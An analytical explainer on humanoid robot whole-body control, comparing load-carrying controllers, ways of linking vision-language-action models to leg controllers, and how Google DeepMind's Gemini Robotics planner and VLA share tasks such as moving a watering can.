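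HULK trains two specialist policies, then trains a third to imitate both. One specialist learns to walk while forces act on the robot's wrists. The other learns to hold objects against the robot's body with its arms and torso. Its maximum load starts at half a kilogram, rises by 10% each time it completes a 20-second attempt, up to 5 kilograms, and falls after each failure. An optimiser of the older kind plans how the centre of mass should move given the load, and the specialists earn reward for staying close to that plan. The optimiser runs only during training.

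Dang's team compared HULK on a real G1 with AMO, FALCON and Thor, a controller that leans the torso to push and pull. The table lists the heaviest load, in kilograms, that each controller managed.

| Task | Thor | AMO | FALCON | HULK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a loaded cart backwards | 130 | 75 | 200 | 300 |
| Carry a load in the hands | 7.25 | 12.25 | 3.62 | 12.25 |
| Carry a small fridge against the chest | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
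| Carry a canister at the side | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 6.1 |

The cart figures are less extreme than they look because the wheels carry the weight and the robot only has to overcome rolling resistance. In the hand-carrying task, the robot also had to stay near a set path. FALCON could hold more than 3.62 kilograms, but it strayed from the path.

In separate trials with the same load for every controller, HULK succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts and the next best, AMO, in 6. Amazon's researchers were testing their own system, with only four to six attempts per task, so small differences mean little. In the canister task, HULK succeeded in all four attempts with 5 kilograms while the other three controllers failed every time, a difference that is harder to dismiss. None of those three had trained with objects resting against the body. The position of the load also matters a great deal, since HULK carried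 twice as much in its hands as at its side.

Even HULK walks inaccurately under a heavy load. In simulation, with 10 kilograms on each forearm, its best specialist missed the commanded forward speed by an average of 0.21 metres per second, although the commands never exceeded 0.5. Errors of that size would make it hard to stop within a few centimetres of a shelf.

### Where these controllers still fail

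Loads that change suddenly are the most obvious gap. In training, each object that HULK's specialist held kept the same mass for the whole attempt and was already in the robot's grasp at the start. Dang and colleagues say they have not shown picking things up, changing grip or rapid changes of contact. A robot that empties a bin does all of these, and its load suddenly gets lighter when the rubbish falls out.

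*Humanoid Rickshaw Pulling* (2026) points out that the robot's body sensors can give nearly identical readings under different loads and cart motions, which may need different responses. A longer history of readings helps the policy tell these situations apart, but only after the load has begun to move the robot.

Twisting forces are another weakness. FALCON was trained with forces that push or pull on the hands but never twist them, and its developers expect it to have trouble with handles and with tools whose weight is off-centre. HULK's wrist training also leaves out twisting forces. A broom twists the wrists whenever its bristles catch, so good results with carts and boxes are weak evidence that a robot can sweep.

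Uneven ground is difficult for AMO, FALCON, SONIC and HULK because they balance without sensing the floor ahead. They can respond to a door sill or a cable only once a foot has landed on it. SONIC's makers also removed stair climbing from the training data, and AMO's optimiser assumes that both feet are on the ground. *PILOT* adds terrain sensing to a single policy for the whole body, which a robot probably needs in a house with steps and rugs.

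None of the learned controllers described here is guaranteed to keep the robot upright. HULK's training uses a filter that corrects leg movements when balance is at risk, and penalises the policy when the filter intervenes, but the finished controller does not include the filter. SONIC has an emergency stop that triggers if a joint moves too fast. It switches every motor to pure damping, so the joints resist movement but no longer hold the positions a two-legged robot needs to stand.

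## How a vision-language-action model is connected to legs as well as arms

A VLA runs too slowly to keep a two-legged robot upright. In *WholeBodyVLA*, for example, the VLA runs on a workstation beside the robot and produces new commands about 10 times a second, while the leg controller runs on the robot 50 times a second. Developers therefore put a faster program between the VLA and the leg motors. The VLA's commands to this program can be as coarse as "walk forwards" or as detailed as a target angle for every joint, and the choice affects which tasks the robot can do and how it fails.

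### Bridging the gap in timing

*OpenHLM* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its VLA takes about 90 milliseconds to turn a camera image into movement. The balance controller beneath it updates every 20 milliseconds, so it updates four or five times before the VLA produces new output.

To fill the gap, the VLA predicts a short sequence of movements instead of a single one:

(a₁, a₂, …, a_H) = π(o, l)

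As before, o is the observation and l is the instruction. H is the number of movements in the sequence, and researchers call the sequence an *action chunk*. If the robot carries out f movements per second, the sequence lasts H/f seconds, and the VLA can compute the next sequence during that time.

The large network can run far less often than the robot needs a new command. Boston Dynamics describes a policy for its humanoid Atlas that predicts 48 movements at a time, enough for 1.6 seconds at 30 per second. The robot usually carries out the first 24, which takes 0.8 seconds, and then the policy predicts a new set of 48 from new images. The network therefore has to run only about 1.25 times a second to supply 30 commands a second.

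Predicting ahead works for a hand's path but not for balance, because an uncorrected error of 1 centimetre can grow to about 14 centimetres in 0.8 seconds. The VLA's sequence therefore contains targets for the body rather than motor torques, so the controller can still respond to a shove that the VLA did not predict.

Long sequences also delay the robot's reactions. A part dropped from 1 metre hits the floor in 0.45 seconds, which may be before Atlas's policy processes another image. The robot can't catch the part but can learn to pick it up. Early versions of the policy could not deal with fallen parts or a bin lid that closed by itself. Boston Dynamics fixed this by recording examples of recovery and retraining the network.

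A faster VLA would shorten the delay, but the robot may perform its task less well. Hu's team used π0.5, a VLA that starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement sequence in 10 steps. Cutting the 10 steps to one reduced the computing time from about 90 to 60 milliseconds but lowered task progress by roughly 20 percentage points. Yet in tests without the robot, the one-step versions had matched recorded movements more closely. The team suspects that the one-step versions produced jerkier movements.

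The controller can also use targets from slightly in the future, because a robot has to shift its weight onto one foot before it lifts the other. Hu and colleagues compared looking ahead by 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 seconds and chose 0.2 seconds as the best compromise between smooth walking and accurate hand movements.

*ViLoMan* (Tian, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested a much slower arrangement on a simulated door-closing task. A general vision-language model sent a new command once a second to a whole-body controller. The robot closed the door in 21% of trials and took almost two minutes on average when it succeeded. A network that updated 50 times a second succeeded in 78% and took about 6 seconds. The slow model had not been trained on the task, so its update rate explains only part of the difference.

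### Four designs

VLAs for manipulation usually output hand positions, while those for navigation output speeds or points along a route, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). In both cases, a separate controller carries out the movement. A whole-body task needs both kinds of output, and developers have combined them in four main ways.

| Design | Input | Output | Typical failure |
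|---|---|---|---|
| Separate modules | A destination for walking, then camera images for manipulation | A route, then arm movements | The robot stops where its arms cannot do the job |
| Arm VLA and walking controller | Camera images and an instruction | Arm targets, plus walking speeds and body height | Small errors in position and heading, and no use of the feet as tools |
| Whole-body targets | Camera images, an instruction and usually joint positions | Targets for hands, torso and feet, or for every joint | The robot stays upright but does not complete the task |
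| Camera to joints | Camera images and joint readings, sometimes touch | Commands for every joint | Small errors build up in situations missing from the training data |

### Separate modules that walk, stop and then manipulate

The simplest design runs one skill at a time. A navigation program takes a destination and outputs a route or walking speeds. Once the robot has stopped, a manipulation policy moves the arms. A planner or a fixed set of rules determines when to switch between them.

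NVIDIA's workflow for its humanoid model GR00T N1.6 combines some of these parts: a navigation system trained on synthetic data, a program that locates the robot from camera images, and a whole-body controller. Engineers can test such parts one at a time, for instance by measuring how far the robot stops from its destination.

The weak point is the switch from walking to manipulation. The drawer experiments with wheeled robots showed that a navigation program can reach its destination within its own tolerance and still leave the arms badly placed. *Introducing Helix 02*, an announcement by the Californian robot maker Figure, criticises the resulting cycle of walking, stopping, stabilising, reaching and grasping as slow and brittle.

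In some trials, a person steered the AgiBot X2 with a joystick. Jiang and colleagues considered a human driver close to the best possible navigation module, so these trials suggest how well this design could do. The robot completed 43 of 75 jobs, compared with 52 when the VLA commanded both the arms and the legs. The operator had not seen how the team recorded its training data, so a navigation program built around the grasping policy might do better.

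Even perfect stopping would not help with pushing a heavy door or sweeping, because these tasks require the robot to step and use its arms at the same time.

### A VLA for the arms and a walking controller for the legs

In this design, the VLA runs the whole time. It outputs joint targets for the arms and a short command for the legs, typically forward speed, sideways speed, turning speed and body height. A walking controller converts those four numbers into leg movements. NVIDIA's *GR00T-WholeBodyControl Documentation* lists controllers that divide control of the body this way for GR00T N1.5 and N1.6.

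The design is popular partly because a VLA that already controls two arms needs only a few extra outputs to make the robot walk, and the team doesn't have to teach it about footsteps.

*WholeBodyVLA* uses a variant with even simpler commands. Instead of speeds, the VLA outputs three numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, for walking forwards or backwards, stepping sideways and turning. A fourth number sets the body height. The VLA takes images from a camera on the robot's head and also outputs the angles of the arm joints.

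Jiang's team reports a success rate of 78.0%, averaged over the two steps of each job. The success rate for complete jobs is 69%. The choice of VLA mattered as well as the choice of leg controller. With the same start-stop controller, OpenVLA-OFT finished 32 of the 75 jobs and GR00T N1.5 finished 25.

*WholeBodyVLA* completed 44 of 75 jobs when the team switched to unfamiliar objects and loads, for example by replacing the carton on the cart with 60 kilograms of barbell plates. The layout of the scene stayed the same, so the test did not cover unfamiliar rooms.

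A better leg controller can reduce errors in stopping and heading, but four numbers still cannot specify a movement such as lifting the right foot onto the pedal of a bin, so the VLA cannot command the foot even if it recognises the pedal.

### Whole-body targets for a single controller

The VLA can send targets for the whole body instead of a speed. One controller then follows them as closely as balance allows. The targets may be positions for the hands and feet, angles for all the joints, or a compressed code for a movement.

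An early example is the policy for Atlas that Toyota Research Institute and Boston Dynamics announced jointly in August 2025 (Toyota Research Institute, 2025). The policy takes images from the robot's head cameras, the state of its body and an instruction. It outputs positions and orientations for the torso, both hands and both feet, along with the neck angle and the joint positions of the grippers. A lower-level, optimisation-based controller plans movements that keep the robot balanced and stop it from hitting itself.

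In the main demonstration, Atlas folds the legs of a robot dog and puts them on a shelf, pulls out a low bin for other parts, and then turns around to clear a second container. It steps, squats and takes a wide stance as it works. An instruction starts each of the three parts. The video is uncut, but Boston Dynamics gives no success rate or number of attempts, so the demonstration can't show how reliable the policy is.

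The policy uses the same commands as the people who steer Atlas to record training examples, so the teleoperation system limits what the policy can learn. An early version of the system tracked the operator's head, hands and chest, but Atlas had to stand still. The company then added foot trackers, so the recorded examples could include steps.

Hu and colleagues measured the effect of this choice. They recorded 40 examples per task with each of three teleoperation systems and trained a VLA on each set. The first system controls the arms separately from the legs. The second tracks only the operator's head and wrists, and a program fills in the leg movements. The third copies the operator's movements to every joint. The table shows average task progress over five trials on a Unitree G1.

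| Task | Arms and legs divided | Head and wrists | Every joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk and place a drinks can | 67% | 40% | 87% |
| Move a cup from a low shelf | 93% | Not possible | 80% |
| Open a pedal bin and throw away a bottle | Not possible | Not possible | 85% |

The pedal bin task gave the clearest result, because only one of the systems could perform it at all. Differences in the other rows are less certain because there were so few trials, and the divided system scored higher on the cup. But the divided system walked awkwardly, taking 42 steps on average to place the can, compared with 12 for the version that controlled every joint. The robot's body also shook more than twice as much under the divided system in the recorded examples.

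The version that controls every joint outputs 34 numbers, 32 for the body and two for the grippers. NVIDIA's SONIC controller turns them into balanced movement. The system averaged 89% progress across eight tasks. Hu's team then compared a version of the system with two humanoid VLAs that used divided control, GR00T N1.6 and Ψ₀. The robot had to collect two named fruits from tables of different heights and put them in separate containers on a tall shelf.

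OpenHLM made 87.5% progress, GR00T N1.6 57.5% and Ψ₀ 48.8%. GR00T N1.6 and Ψ₀ both grasped poorly and tended to repeat a standard arm movement instead of reaching for the named fruit, problems that have little to do with the legs. The test is therefore better evidence for OpenHLM as a complete system than for its whole-body targets as an interface.

NVIDIA has taken a similar approach. Luo and colleagues connected GR00T N1.5, a VLA, to SONIC. The VLA outputs 14 joint angles for the hands and a compressed code of 64 numbers, which SONIC turns into a whole-body movement. The team demonstrated this setup on four tasks with a real G1, and used a simpler interface for a fifth. The 2026 survey reports that NVIDIA documents whole-body control with SONIC for GR00T N1.7.

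Wang and colleagues provide the largest set of results for this design. In October 2026 they tested 12 policies, all connected to SONIC, on simulated household tasks. The best, XR-1, succeeded in 80.2% of trials on familiar tasks but 25.2% on new tasks in familiar rooms. On new tasks in new rooms, the highest success rate for any policy was 15.5%.

Even on familiar tasks, the models succeeded less often when they had to combine skills. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 82.3% of trials on single-skill tasks and 54.1% on tasks that combined several skills, often with walking in between. For SmolVLA, a smaller model, success fell from 73.9% to 17.4%. A VLA therefore cannot necessarily combine walking and reaching just because its controller can do both.

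The team also tested three of the policies on a real G1, after training each policy on 50 real-robot examples of each task. Each policy had 10 trials at opening a fridge, 10 at carrying a cup from a shelf to a desk and 10 at handling boxes on a conveyor. XR-1 succeeded in 21 of its 30 trials, GR00T N1.7 in 16 and Fast-WAM in 14.

### One network from camera to joints

The most unified design removes the intermediate command between the VLA and the controller. A single network, or several networks trained together, maps camera images to commands for all the joints, so information about a door or a bin can directly affect how the legs move.

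Figure presents Helix 02, which it introduced in January 2026, as "a single neural system" that controls the whole body from pixels. It has three networks:

- System 2 interprets the scene and the instruction, and sends a numerical code for the current goal.
- System 1 combines that code with head and palm cameras, fingertip touch sensors and body readings. It outputs targets for every joint 200 times a second.
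- System 0 follows those targets and keeps the robot balanced. It runs 1,000 times a second.

Figure trained System 0 in simulation, using more than 1,000 hours of human movement. Despite the company's description, Helix 02 therefore still has a balance layer that receives joint targets. OpenHLM has a similar arrangement, but Helix 02's targets arrive 20 times as often and include individual fingers.

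In Figure's main demonstration, a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, using 61 actions. It closes a drawer with its hip and lifts the dishwasher door with its foot while its hands are full. A VLA that could send only walking speeds could not command either movement. Figure's later announcement, *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, adds opening doors and pushing furniture, which Figure says needed only new data and no change to the core algorithm. Figure's account of the dishwasher test does not include the number of attempts or the success rate.

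Figure tested Helix 2.5, released in September 2026, in 30 homes that had not supplied any training data. The tasks were tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026) reports in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* that pretraining on recordings of people raised the success rate from 9% to 56%, with the task data and network design unchanged. The robot retried after a failed grasp, but took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

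The company calls this "zero-shot", meaning without specific training. An explainer on a Korean developer forum, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), points out that only the homes and objects were new. Figure had trained a separate policy for each of the three chores from the same base model. The 56% therefore measures how well the robot performs practised chores in an unfamiliar home, which is still a much harder test than repeating them in one kitchen.

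*ViLoMan* comes closer to removing the layers. Its network takes four small depth images, which record distance instead of colour, and the recent state of the joints. It outputs targets for all 29 joints of a G1 robot at 50 times a second, and ordinary motor feedback moves the joints towards them. A real robot running the network walked up to a door and closed it in 32 of 40 trials.

The network is small enough to run on the robot's own computer, which avoids the timing gap. But it doesn't take language instructions and was built for one task, so it is not a VLA. A network large enough to interpret a wide range of instructions would bring the timing gap back.

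Tian and colleagues also trained in layers, starting with a general controller that copies human movements. They then trained additional networks, which had the door's exact position, to correct the controller's output for the door. The final network learned to produce the same joint commands from depth images alone.

A version trained only on recordings stayed stable in 57% of simulated trials and closed the door in 32%. Small mistakes took it into positions that the recordings did not cover, where it made larger mistakes. The final version practised in simulation while the teachers supplied the right command for whatever position it reached. It stayed stable in 99.8% of trials.

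Another way to unify the system is to put codes for the movements of body parts into the same vocabulary as language, so that one network produces both. *Humanoid Loco-Manipulation With Discrete VLA Model* (2026) takes this approach and contrasts it with *WholeBodyVLA*, which passes its predicted codes to a separate decoder and leg controller.

### The argument for layers

Supporters of layered control argue that it makes a robot easier to test. Engineers can measure balance before they connect a VLA, as Luo's team did with SONIC. If the complete robot fails, they can check whether the VLA sent a bad target or the controller failed to reach a good one, as Jiang's team did by replacing only the leg controller.

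One controller can also serve many models. SONIC has worked with GR00T N1.5, OpenHLM and the 12 policies in Wang's tests. *ω-0* (2026), a model that predicts both how to move and what the camera will see next, also produces commands in a format SONIC accepts. *HLO-AMP* (2026) takes the same approach with reinforcement learning, training a controller, freezing it, and then training a second policy on top to move objects.

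The best evidence that a VLA can be reused on a humanoid comes from Hu and colleagues. They started with π0.5, which had been trained on fixed and wheeled robots with two arms but never on a humanoid. After training on 40 examples of each of four whole-body tasks, it made 91% progress. The same network made only 60% when it started with image and language training but no robot data, and 42% when it started from random weights. The grasping skills π0.5 had already learned, including trying again after a failed grasp, carried over to a body with legs. SONIC probably made this easier, because the VLA did not have to learn to balance.

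The safety argument for a separate controller is that, once tested, it will keep the robot standing even if the VLA makes a mistake. The door test gives this some support, since a version that sent its commands through SONIC stayed stable in 98.5% of trials, although it closed the door in only 58.3%. But the single network without a separate controller stayed stable in 99.8%, so the separate controller did not reduce falls in this test. The way the team trained the single network made a far larger difference than the separate controller did.

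Dividing control into layers lets engineers check or limit commands before they reach the motors. In *HLO-AMP*, a conversion step keeps every command within the range the controller was trained on. Such limits could matter a great deal near people, but they do not prove that the robot will stay upright.

### The argument for joint training

The argument against layers is that each one discards information. If a robot pushes a door that is heavier than expected, a VLA that sends walking speeds can command a faster walk, but not a wider stance or a lean into the door. The leg controller, which has no camera, may respond to the resistance as if someone had shoved the robot. A network that both processes the images and controls the joints can learn to make the robot lean before its hands touch the door.

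The door test is the most direct evidence. Tian's team trained one network to output joint commands and another to output the 64-number code for SONIC, using the same kind of teacher for both. In 530 simulated trials each, the joint-command network closed the door 77.6% of the time and the SONIC network 58.3%. Both nearly always stayed upright, and their successful trials took about the same time.

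This result comes from one task, tested by the developers of the winning system. They also kept the SONIC controller frozen, although its general training had not prepared it for the forces of a closing door. Training it further might have narrowed the gap. *REFINE-DP* found that adjusting a planner and a controller together for the T1 humanoid improved success and accuracy more than adjusting either alone.

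Joint training can also make learning harder. Before training its VLA, Jiang's team trained networks to recognise movements in video. The VLA reached the 78.0% success rate with separate networks for walking and manipulation, and 66.0% with a single network for both. The camera hardly moves in manipulation videos, but the whole view shifts in walking videos, so a single network can misidentify camera movement as arm movement.

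In Wang's comparison of controllers, ALMI had the highest success rate with GR00T N1.7 on single-skill tasks. ALMI has separate policies for the upper and lower body, so a more unified controller was not always better. But ALMI also fell more often than SONIC during trials that counted as successes, so choosing a controller by success rate alone could favour a less safe one.

The two approaches are more alike than their descriptions suggest. Helix 02 keeps a separate balance network, and layered systems such as OpenHLM now send targets for the whole body instead of a few walking speeds. The early stages of *ViLoMan*'s training suggest a compromise. The general movement controller kept the robot upright in every simulated test trial but closed the door in only 4.5%, even when it had a complete movement to copy. Success rose to 84.9% when the controller was frozen and a second network added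 corrections for the door. Those corrections relied on exact information about the door that a real robot would have to estimate from its cameras, but they show that a team can keep a tested controller and still adapt it to the forces of a particular task.

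## How the Gemini models turn an instruction into whole-body movement

In the July 2026 demonstration of Gemini Robotics 2, Google DeepMind told Apollo 2 to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". Parada said the robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put it where it belonged. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* adds that the robot bent down to place the can.

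The instruction includes nothing about a table, walking or bending, so the software has to work those out. For jobs lasting several minutes, Google DeepMind divides the work between an ER model (Gemini Robotics ER 2) and a VLA. The watering-can task may not have needed both. In describing the demonstration, Parada credits the VLA and does not mention ER 2, and Google DeepMind (2025) had already described the 1.5 VLA as able to split a longer task into shorter segments by itself. The task is still a useful example of how the two models would share a job.

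### From a sentence to a series of steps

ER 2 receives the instruction and video from the robot's cameras. It has to find the can, identify the green bin on the lowest shelf and choose a first step, such as walking to the table. Google DeepMind built ER 2 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and added training data on physical reasoning, according to the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). ER 2 can therefore draw on general knowledge of things like watering cans and shelves, which few robot recordings would cover.

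ER 2 outputs only text, so it acts through *function calls*. A developer gives it a list of functions, such as one that runs the VLA with a given instruction. To call a function, ER 2 writes the function's name and inputs, such as "pick up the watering can", in a fixed format. Ordinary software reads this text and starts the VLA while ER 2 keeps processing the video.

The function does not have to run a VLA. Google also connected ER 2 to Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, and had the robot fetch a packet of popcorn. ER 2 called one set of functions for navigation and another for moving the arm, so walking and grasping were separate modules. Google published the code, so anyone can inspect how ER 2 commands Spot to walk, but they can't do this for Apollo 2.

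Google tested ER 2's use of such functions with a VLA on a real robot, with a VLA in simulation, and with a person steering the robot remotely. ER 2 did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, in all three setups. The remote operator helps isolate planning errors, because if the job still fails when a skilled person carries out each step, the plan was probably at fault.

Planning also takes time. Parada wrote that the July system could handle jobs with hundreds of decisions. If a robot paused for two seconds at each of 200 decisions, the pauses would add almost seven minutes. To reduce this delay, Google has ER 2 work out the next step while the robot carries out the current one. Google's developer page, *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview*, lists a separate streaming version of the model, and the ordinary version does not support the live connection that continuous video needs.

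Google says this removes the "stop-and-think" pauses, but The Next Web reported that the robots in the July release paused to work out moves that a person would make without thinking. Both could be true, since the VLA may also take time to reason, and a fast planner would not shorten that delay.

Google DeepMind says that users of version 2 can redirect the robot in everyday language while it works. If someone asked for a different bin while Apollo 2 was carrying the can, ER 2 would have to change the remaining steps without repeating the finished ones, because the robot would already be holding the can.

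### From a step to movement

The VLA turns the current step into movement. Google DeepMind has given few details of the version 2 VLA's inputs and outputs, but it has described two closely related models. On-Device 2, the smaller VLA from the same release, takes text, camera images and numerical readings of the robot's own state, and outputs movements as numbers, according to its model card. The 1.5 VLA could output text as well as movements, according to its web page, *Gemini Robotics 1.5*.

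The version 2 VLA probably works in much the same way but outputs many more numbers. If it commands every axis of two SharpaWave hands directly, it must output 44 numbers for the hands alone.

A program faster than the VLA almost certainly keeps Apollo 2 upright. Google DeepMind reported a delay of about 250 milliseconds between a camera image and the resulting movement in its March 2025 technical report on the first Gemini Robotics. The newer VLA may be faster, but it would have to be many times faster to match other groups' balance controllers.

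The table shows how the three programs would probably share the watering-can task. The roles of the first two follow Google DeepMind's general description of its models. The role of the third is inferred from how other humanoids work.

| Stage | ER 2 | VLA | Whole-body controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Finds the can and the bin, chooses a step | Waits for an instruction | Keeps the robot standing |
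| Walk to the table | Checks whether the robot has arrived | Guides the body towards the can | Places the feet and corrects sway |
| Pick up the can | Checks that the can is in the hand | Shapes the hand and closes it on the handle | Shifts the body to offset the weight |
| Walk to the shelves | Tracks progress, watches for a dropped can | Guides the body and holds the can clear of obstacles | Steps with a load on one side |
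| Put the can in the bin | Checks that the can is in the bin | Bends, reaches in and opens the hand | Keeps the robot balanced in a low posture |

In this arrangement, ER 2 never commands the joints directly. If the robot stops too far from the shelf, ER 2 can request another step forward, but it cannot extend the arm or widen the stance. The VLA has to correct small position errors as the robot moves. Otherwise, the robot will fail in the same way as the robots that stopped in the wrong place.

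### Judging when a step is finished

ER 2 also has to detect whether each step has worked. If it calls for the next step too soon, the robot may walk away from the table without the can, and if it never detects success, the robot may keep reaching for a can that is already in the bin. ER 2 uses continuous video instead of single snapshots, which Google says helps it catch spills, slips and misalignments as they happen.

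Google tested two parts of this ability. In the first test, *progress classification*, ER 2 had to place each frame of a video in one of five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. It chose the right band for 57.4% of frames, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

Many of those errors may be harmless. If Apollo 2 is halfway to the shelves and ER 2 puts the job in the 60–80% band instead of 40–60%, the next command is the same. An error matters much more if the can has fallen on the floor and ER 2 still rates the job as nearly complete, because the robot will then put an empty hand in the bin. Google has not published how far off the wrong answers were, so the 57.4% figure is consistent with mostly small errors or with many large ones. Averaging over several frames may not help much, since neighbouring frames look almost the same and ER 2 is likely to repeat its mistake.

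Progress bands are also too coarse to show when a job is finished. The top band starts at 80%, so the robot could be in that band while it is still bending over the bin with the can in its hand. The bands are more useful for recovery. If the can slips out on the way to the shelves, the progress estimate should fall, and ER 2 can have the VLA pick the can up again without restarting the job.

The second test, *moment finding*, measures how well ER 2 identifies the frame in which a key event happens. ER 2 was 91.3% accurate, with a mean error of 0.96 seconds. Google's announcement doesn't define what counts as accurate, but the standard can hardly be the exact frame, because the mean error is about 29 frames at 30 frames a second.

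The 0.96-second average could also come from very different patterns of error. ER 2 might miss by about a second nearly every time. At the other extreme, if 91.3% of its answers were exactly right and the average included every answer, the rest would be wrong by an average of 0.96/0.087, or about 11 seconds. A robot can be built to tolerate a regular one-second error, for example by waiting before each new step, but an occasional 11-second error could make Apollo 2 try to put down the can while the robot was still at the table.

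### What an error of one second means for a walking robot

Google DeepMind has not published Apollo 2's walking speed. At a gentle 0.3 metres per second, the robot would cover 29 centimetres in 0.96 seconds, the model's average error in finding a moment, and at 0.5 metres per second it would cover 48 centimetres. If the bin is 30 centimetres across and the robot aims for the middle, the can must land within 15 centimetres of that point. At either speed, a robot that let go a second early while walking would miss the bin and drop the can on the floor in front of the shelf.

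The danger is smaller if the robot stops walking first. If it then lowers the can at 10 centimetres per second, letting go 0.96 seconds early drops the can about 10 centimetres. A watering can should survive that, though a full one would spill. Letting go late can also be unsafe, because the hand may keep moving down and press the can into the bottom of the bin until the VLA or the controller stops it.

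The 0.96 seconds measures how far ER 2's answer is from the true moment in the video and does not include the time the robot waits for that answer. Google says only that ER 2 responds in under a second. If it took half a second, a robot walking at 0.3 metres per second would travel another 15 centimetres before it received the answer.

It makes sense for the VLA to open the hand, using its own recent camera images, and for ER 2 to check afterwards that the can is in the bin. An average timing error then mostly causes a delay, as long as the robot stands still between steps. This fits Parada's description of ER 2 coordinating with the VLA and tracking progress until the task is done. But Google's example of moment finding is knowing when to stop pouring coffee. If ER 2 had to give that command itself, and the coffee flowed at 30 millilitres per second, an average error would put about 29 millilitres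 too much or too little in the cup.

The model card for ER 2 rules out safety-critical use, including any work in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A factory that wanted a humanoid to release heavy parts near people would therefore need some other safeguard against a badly timed release.

### One VLA or two

Press accounts of the July release differ on how many VLAs control the robot. Will Knight's report for WIRED describes two that together move the robot's whole body and its hands or grippers. Many readers would take this to mean one model for the body and another for the hands. The Decoder, The Next Web and The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026) describe a single model that controls both.

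The number of accounts on each side is weak evidence of which side is right, because The Robot Report follows Google DeepMind's announcement almost word for word and the others also rely on the company's material. Knight interviewed Parada, so WIRED had its own source.

A simple explanation, based on Google DeepMind's list of models, is that the July release included two VLAs, but the company divided them by where they run, not by body part. Gemini Robotics 2 is the large VLA, which controls humanoids "from feet to fingertips" as well as two-armed robots. On-Device 2 is the small one, for robots without a network connection. On-Device 2 cannot be the body model in WIRED's account, because whole-body control is outside its scope. It would also be a poor choice for a SharpaWave hand because, according to its model card, it has limited ability to control robots with many degrees of freedom.

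humanoid.guide reports that one checkpoint controlled Apollo 2 with two kinds of hand, and also the Franka Duo, which supports the same conclusion. WIRED was most likely right about the number of VLAs but wrong, or at least unclear, about what each one does.

"One model" means that Google DeepMind trained the VLA as a unit and saved it as a single checkpoint, which could still contain separate parts for the legs and the hands. Figure, for example, presents Helix 02 as one system although it contains three networks.

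### What is known about the link to the legs

In July 2026, Google DeepMind published model cards for ER 2 and On-Device 2, along with a safety technical report on Gemini Robotics 2. Its web page for the 2.5 version of the large VLA, the model that controls the legs, lists neither a model card nor a technical report, though the page for the 1.5 VLA links to both. These documents may exist elsewhere or appear later.

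*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) seems to be the most recent full technical report on how the VLA and the ER model work together. It presents a new network design and the motion transfer method, but the 1.5 model controlled only a humanoid's upper body, so the report does not explain how the models' control extends to the legs.

Google DeepMind has not explained in its announcements or model cards what the VLA sends to Apollo 2's legs. It has also not disclosed how often the VLA updates, whether the VLA runs on the robot, or whether Google DeepMind or Apptronik wrote the program that keeps the robot standing.

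In the watering-can task, Apollo 2 walks, picks something up, walks again and puts it down. A robot with separate modules for walking and grasping could do all of that, so even a close observer could not infer the design from watching the task. A better test would require the robot to step while its hands push on something, such as a heavy door, or to use a foot as a tool, such as to open a pedal bin.

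The company says that one VLA controls the whole humanoid, from feet to fingertips, which is evidence against separate modules. That description would be misleading if the VLA moved only the arms and a navigation program did the walking.

Some evidence also suggests that a separate balance controller runs beneath the VLA. In the On-Device 2 model card, Google DeepMind recommends using low-level controllers for balance, force control and collision-free motion planning. On-Device 2 does not control whole bodies, but the reasons for this advice apply even more to a model that does. The shared checkpoint also suggests a separate controller, because the Franka Duo has no legs and would have no use for a balance network made for Apollo 2. It would be simpler to give each robot its own controller and keep the VLA the same.

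The most likely design is therefore a VLA that sends targets to a faster controller. Those targets could be arm positions plus a walking speed and body height, or cover the whole body. Google DeepMind's wording slightly favours whole-body targets, but it is promotional and therefore weak evidence for a technical detail. A design like Helix 02's, with a fast balance network built into the model, would also fit what the company has published.

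### What version 2.5 changed

Google DeepMind kept planning separate from movement in November. In a trial of Gemini Robotics 2.5 with Mercedes-Benz, Apollo 2 did kitting with metal brackets at car plants in Hungary and Germany. The ER model tracked the overall workflow while 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) and 宋's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026).

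Neither account mentions the robot's legs, and a robot can do much of the work of kitting while standing still. The trial is therefore good evidence that an ER model and the 2.5 VLA can work together on a real job, but not that they can combine walking and grasping.

Neither account gives a version number for the ER model, but it was presumably ER 2. A model from the main Gemini line might eventually take over the planning, since 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind tested Gemini 4 Argon's resistance to disguised harmful requests aimed at robots, with ER 2 as the previous-generation baseline. However, 凤凰网 does not connect Argon with the robots at Mercedes-Benz.

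The other improvements in the November coverage mostly concern the hands. Daws (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for factory humanoids*, reports that the release helps robots handle everyday tools and delicate, flexible objects. 凤凰网 lists test tasks that include serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette.

The only new claim about the legs is that Gemini Robotics 2.5 balances the robot's centre of gravity as it moves. This may mean that the VLA chooses steps and postures that are easy to balance, such as moving closer to a shelf before reaching into it, while a controller still makes the rapid corrections. That is more plausible than the literal reading, in which the VLA does the balancing itself and would need a much faster network or a fast part inside it. Google DeepMind's wording supports the looser reading because it contrasts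 stepping, squatting and bending with reaching from a fixed position. But version 2 could already walk and crouch in July, so the claim may describe an existing ability in more detail.

凤凰网 reports that version 2.5 also completed tasks 20% to 30% faster than an earlier baseline in Google DeepMind's laboratory tests. If Apollo 2's walking sped up by 30% as well, from 0.3 to 0.39 metres per second, the robot would cover 37 centimetres instead of 29 during ER 2's average timing error. A faster VLA therefore needs either a planner with better timing or a firm rule that the robot stops before it lets go of an object.

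## How the combined skill is trained

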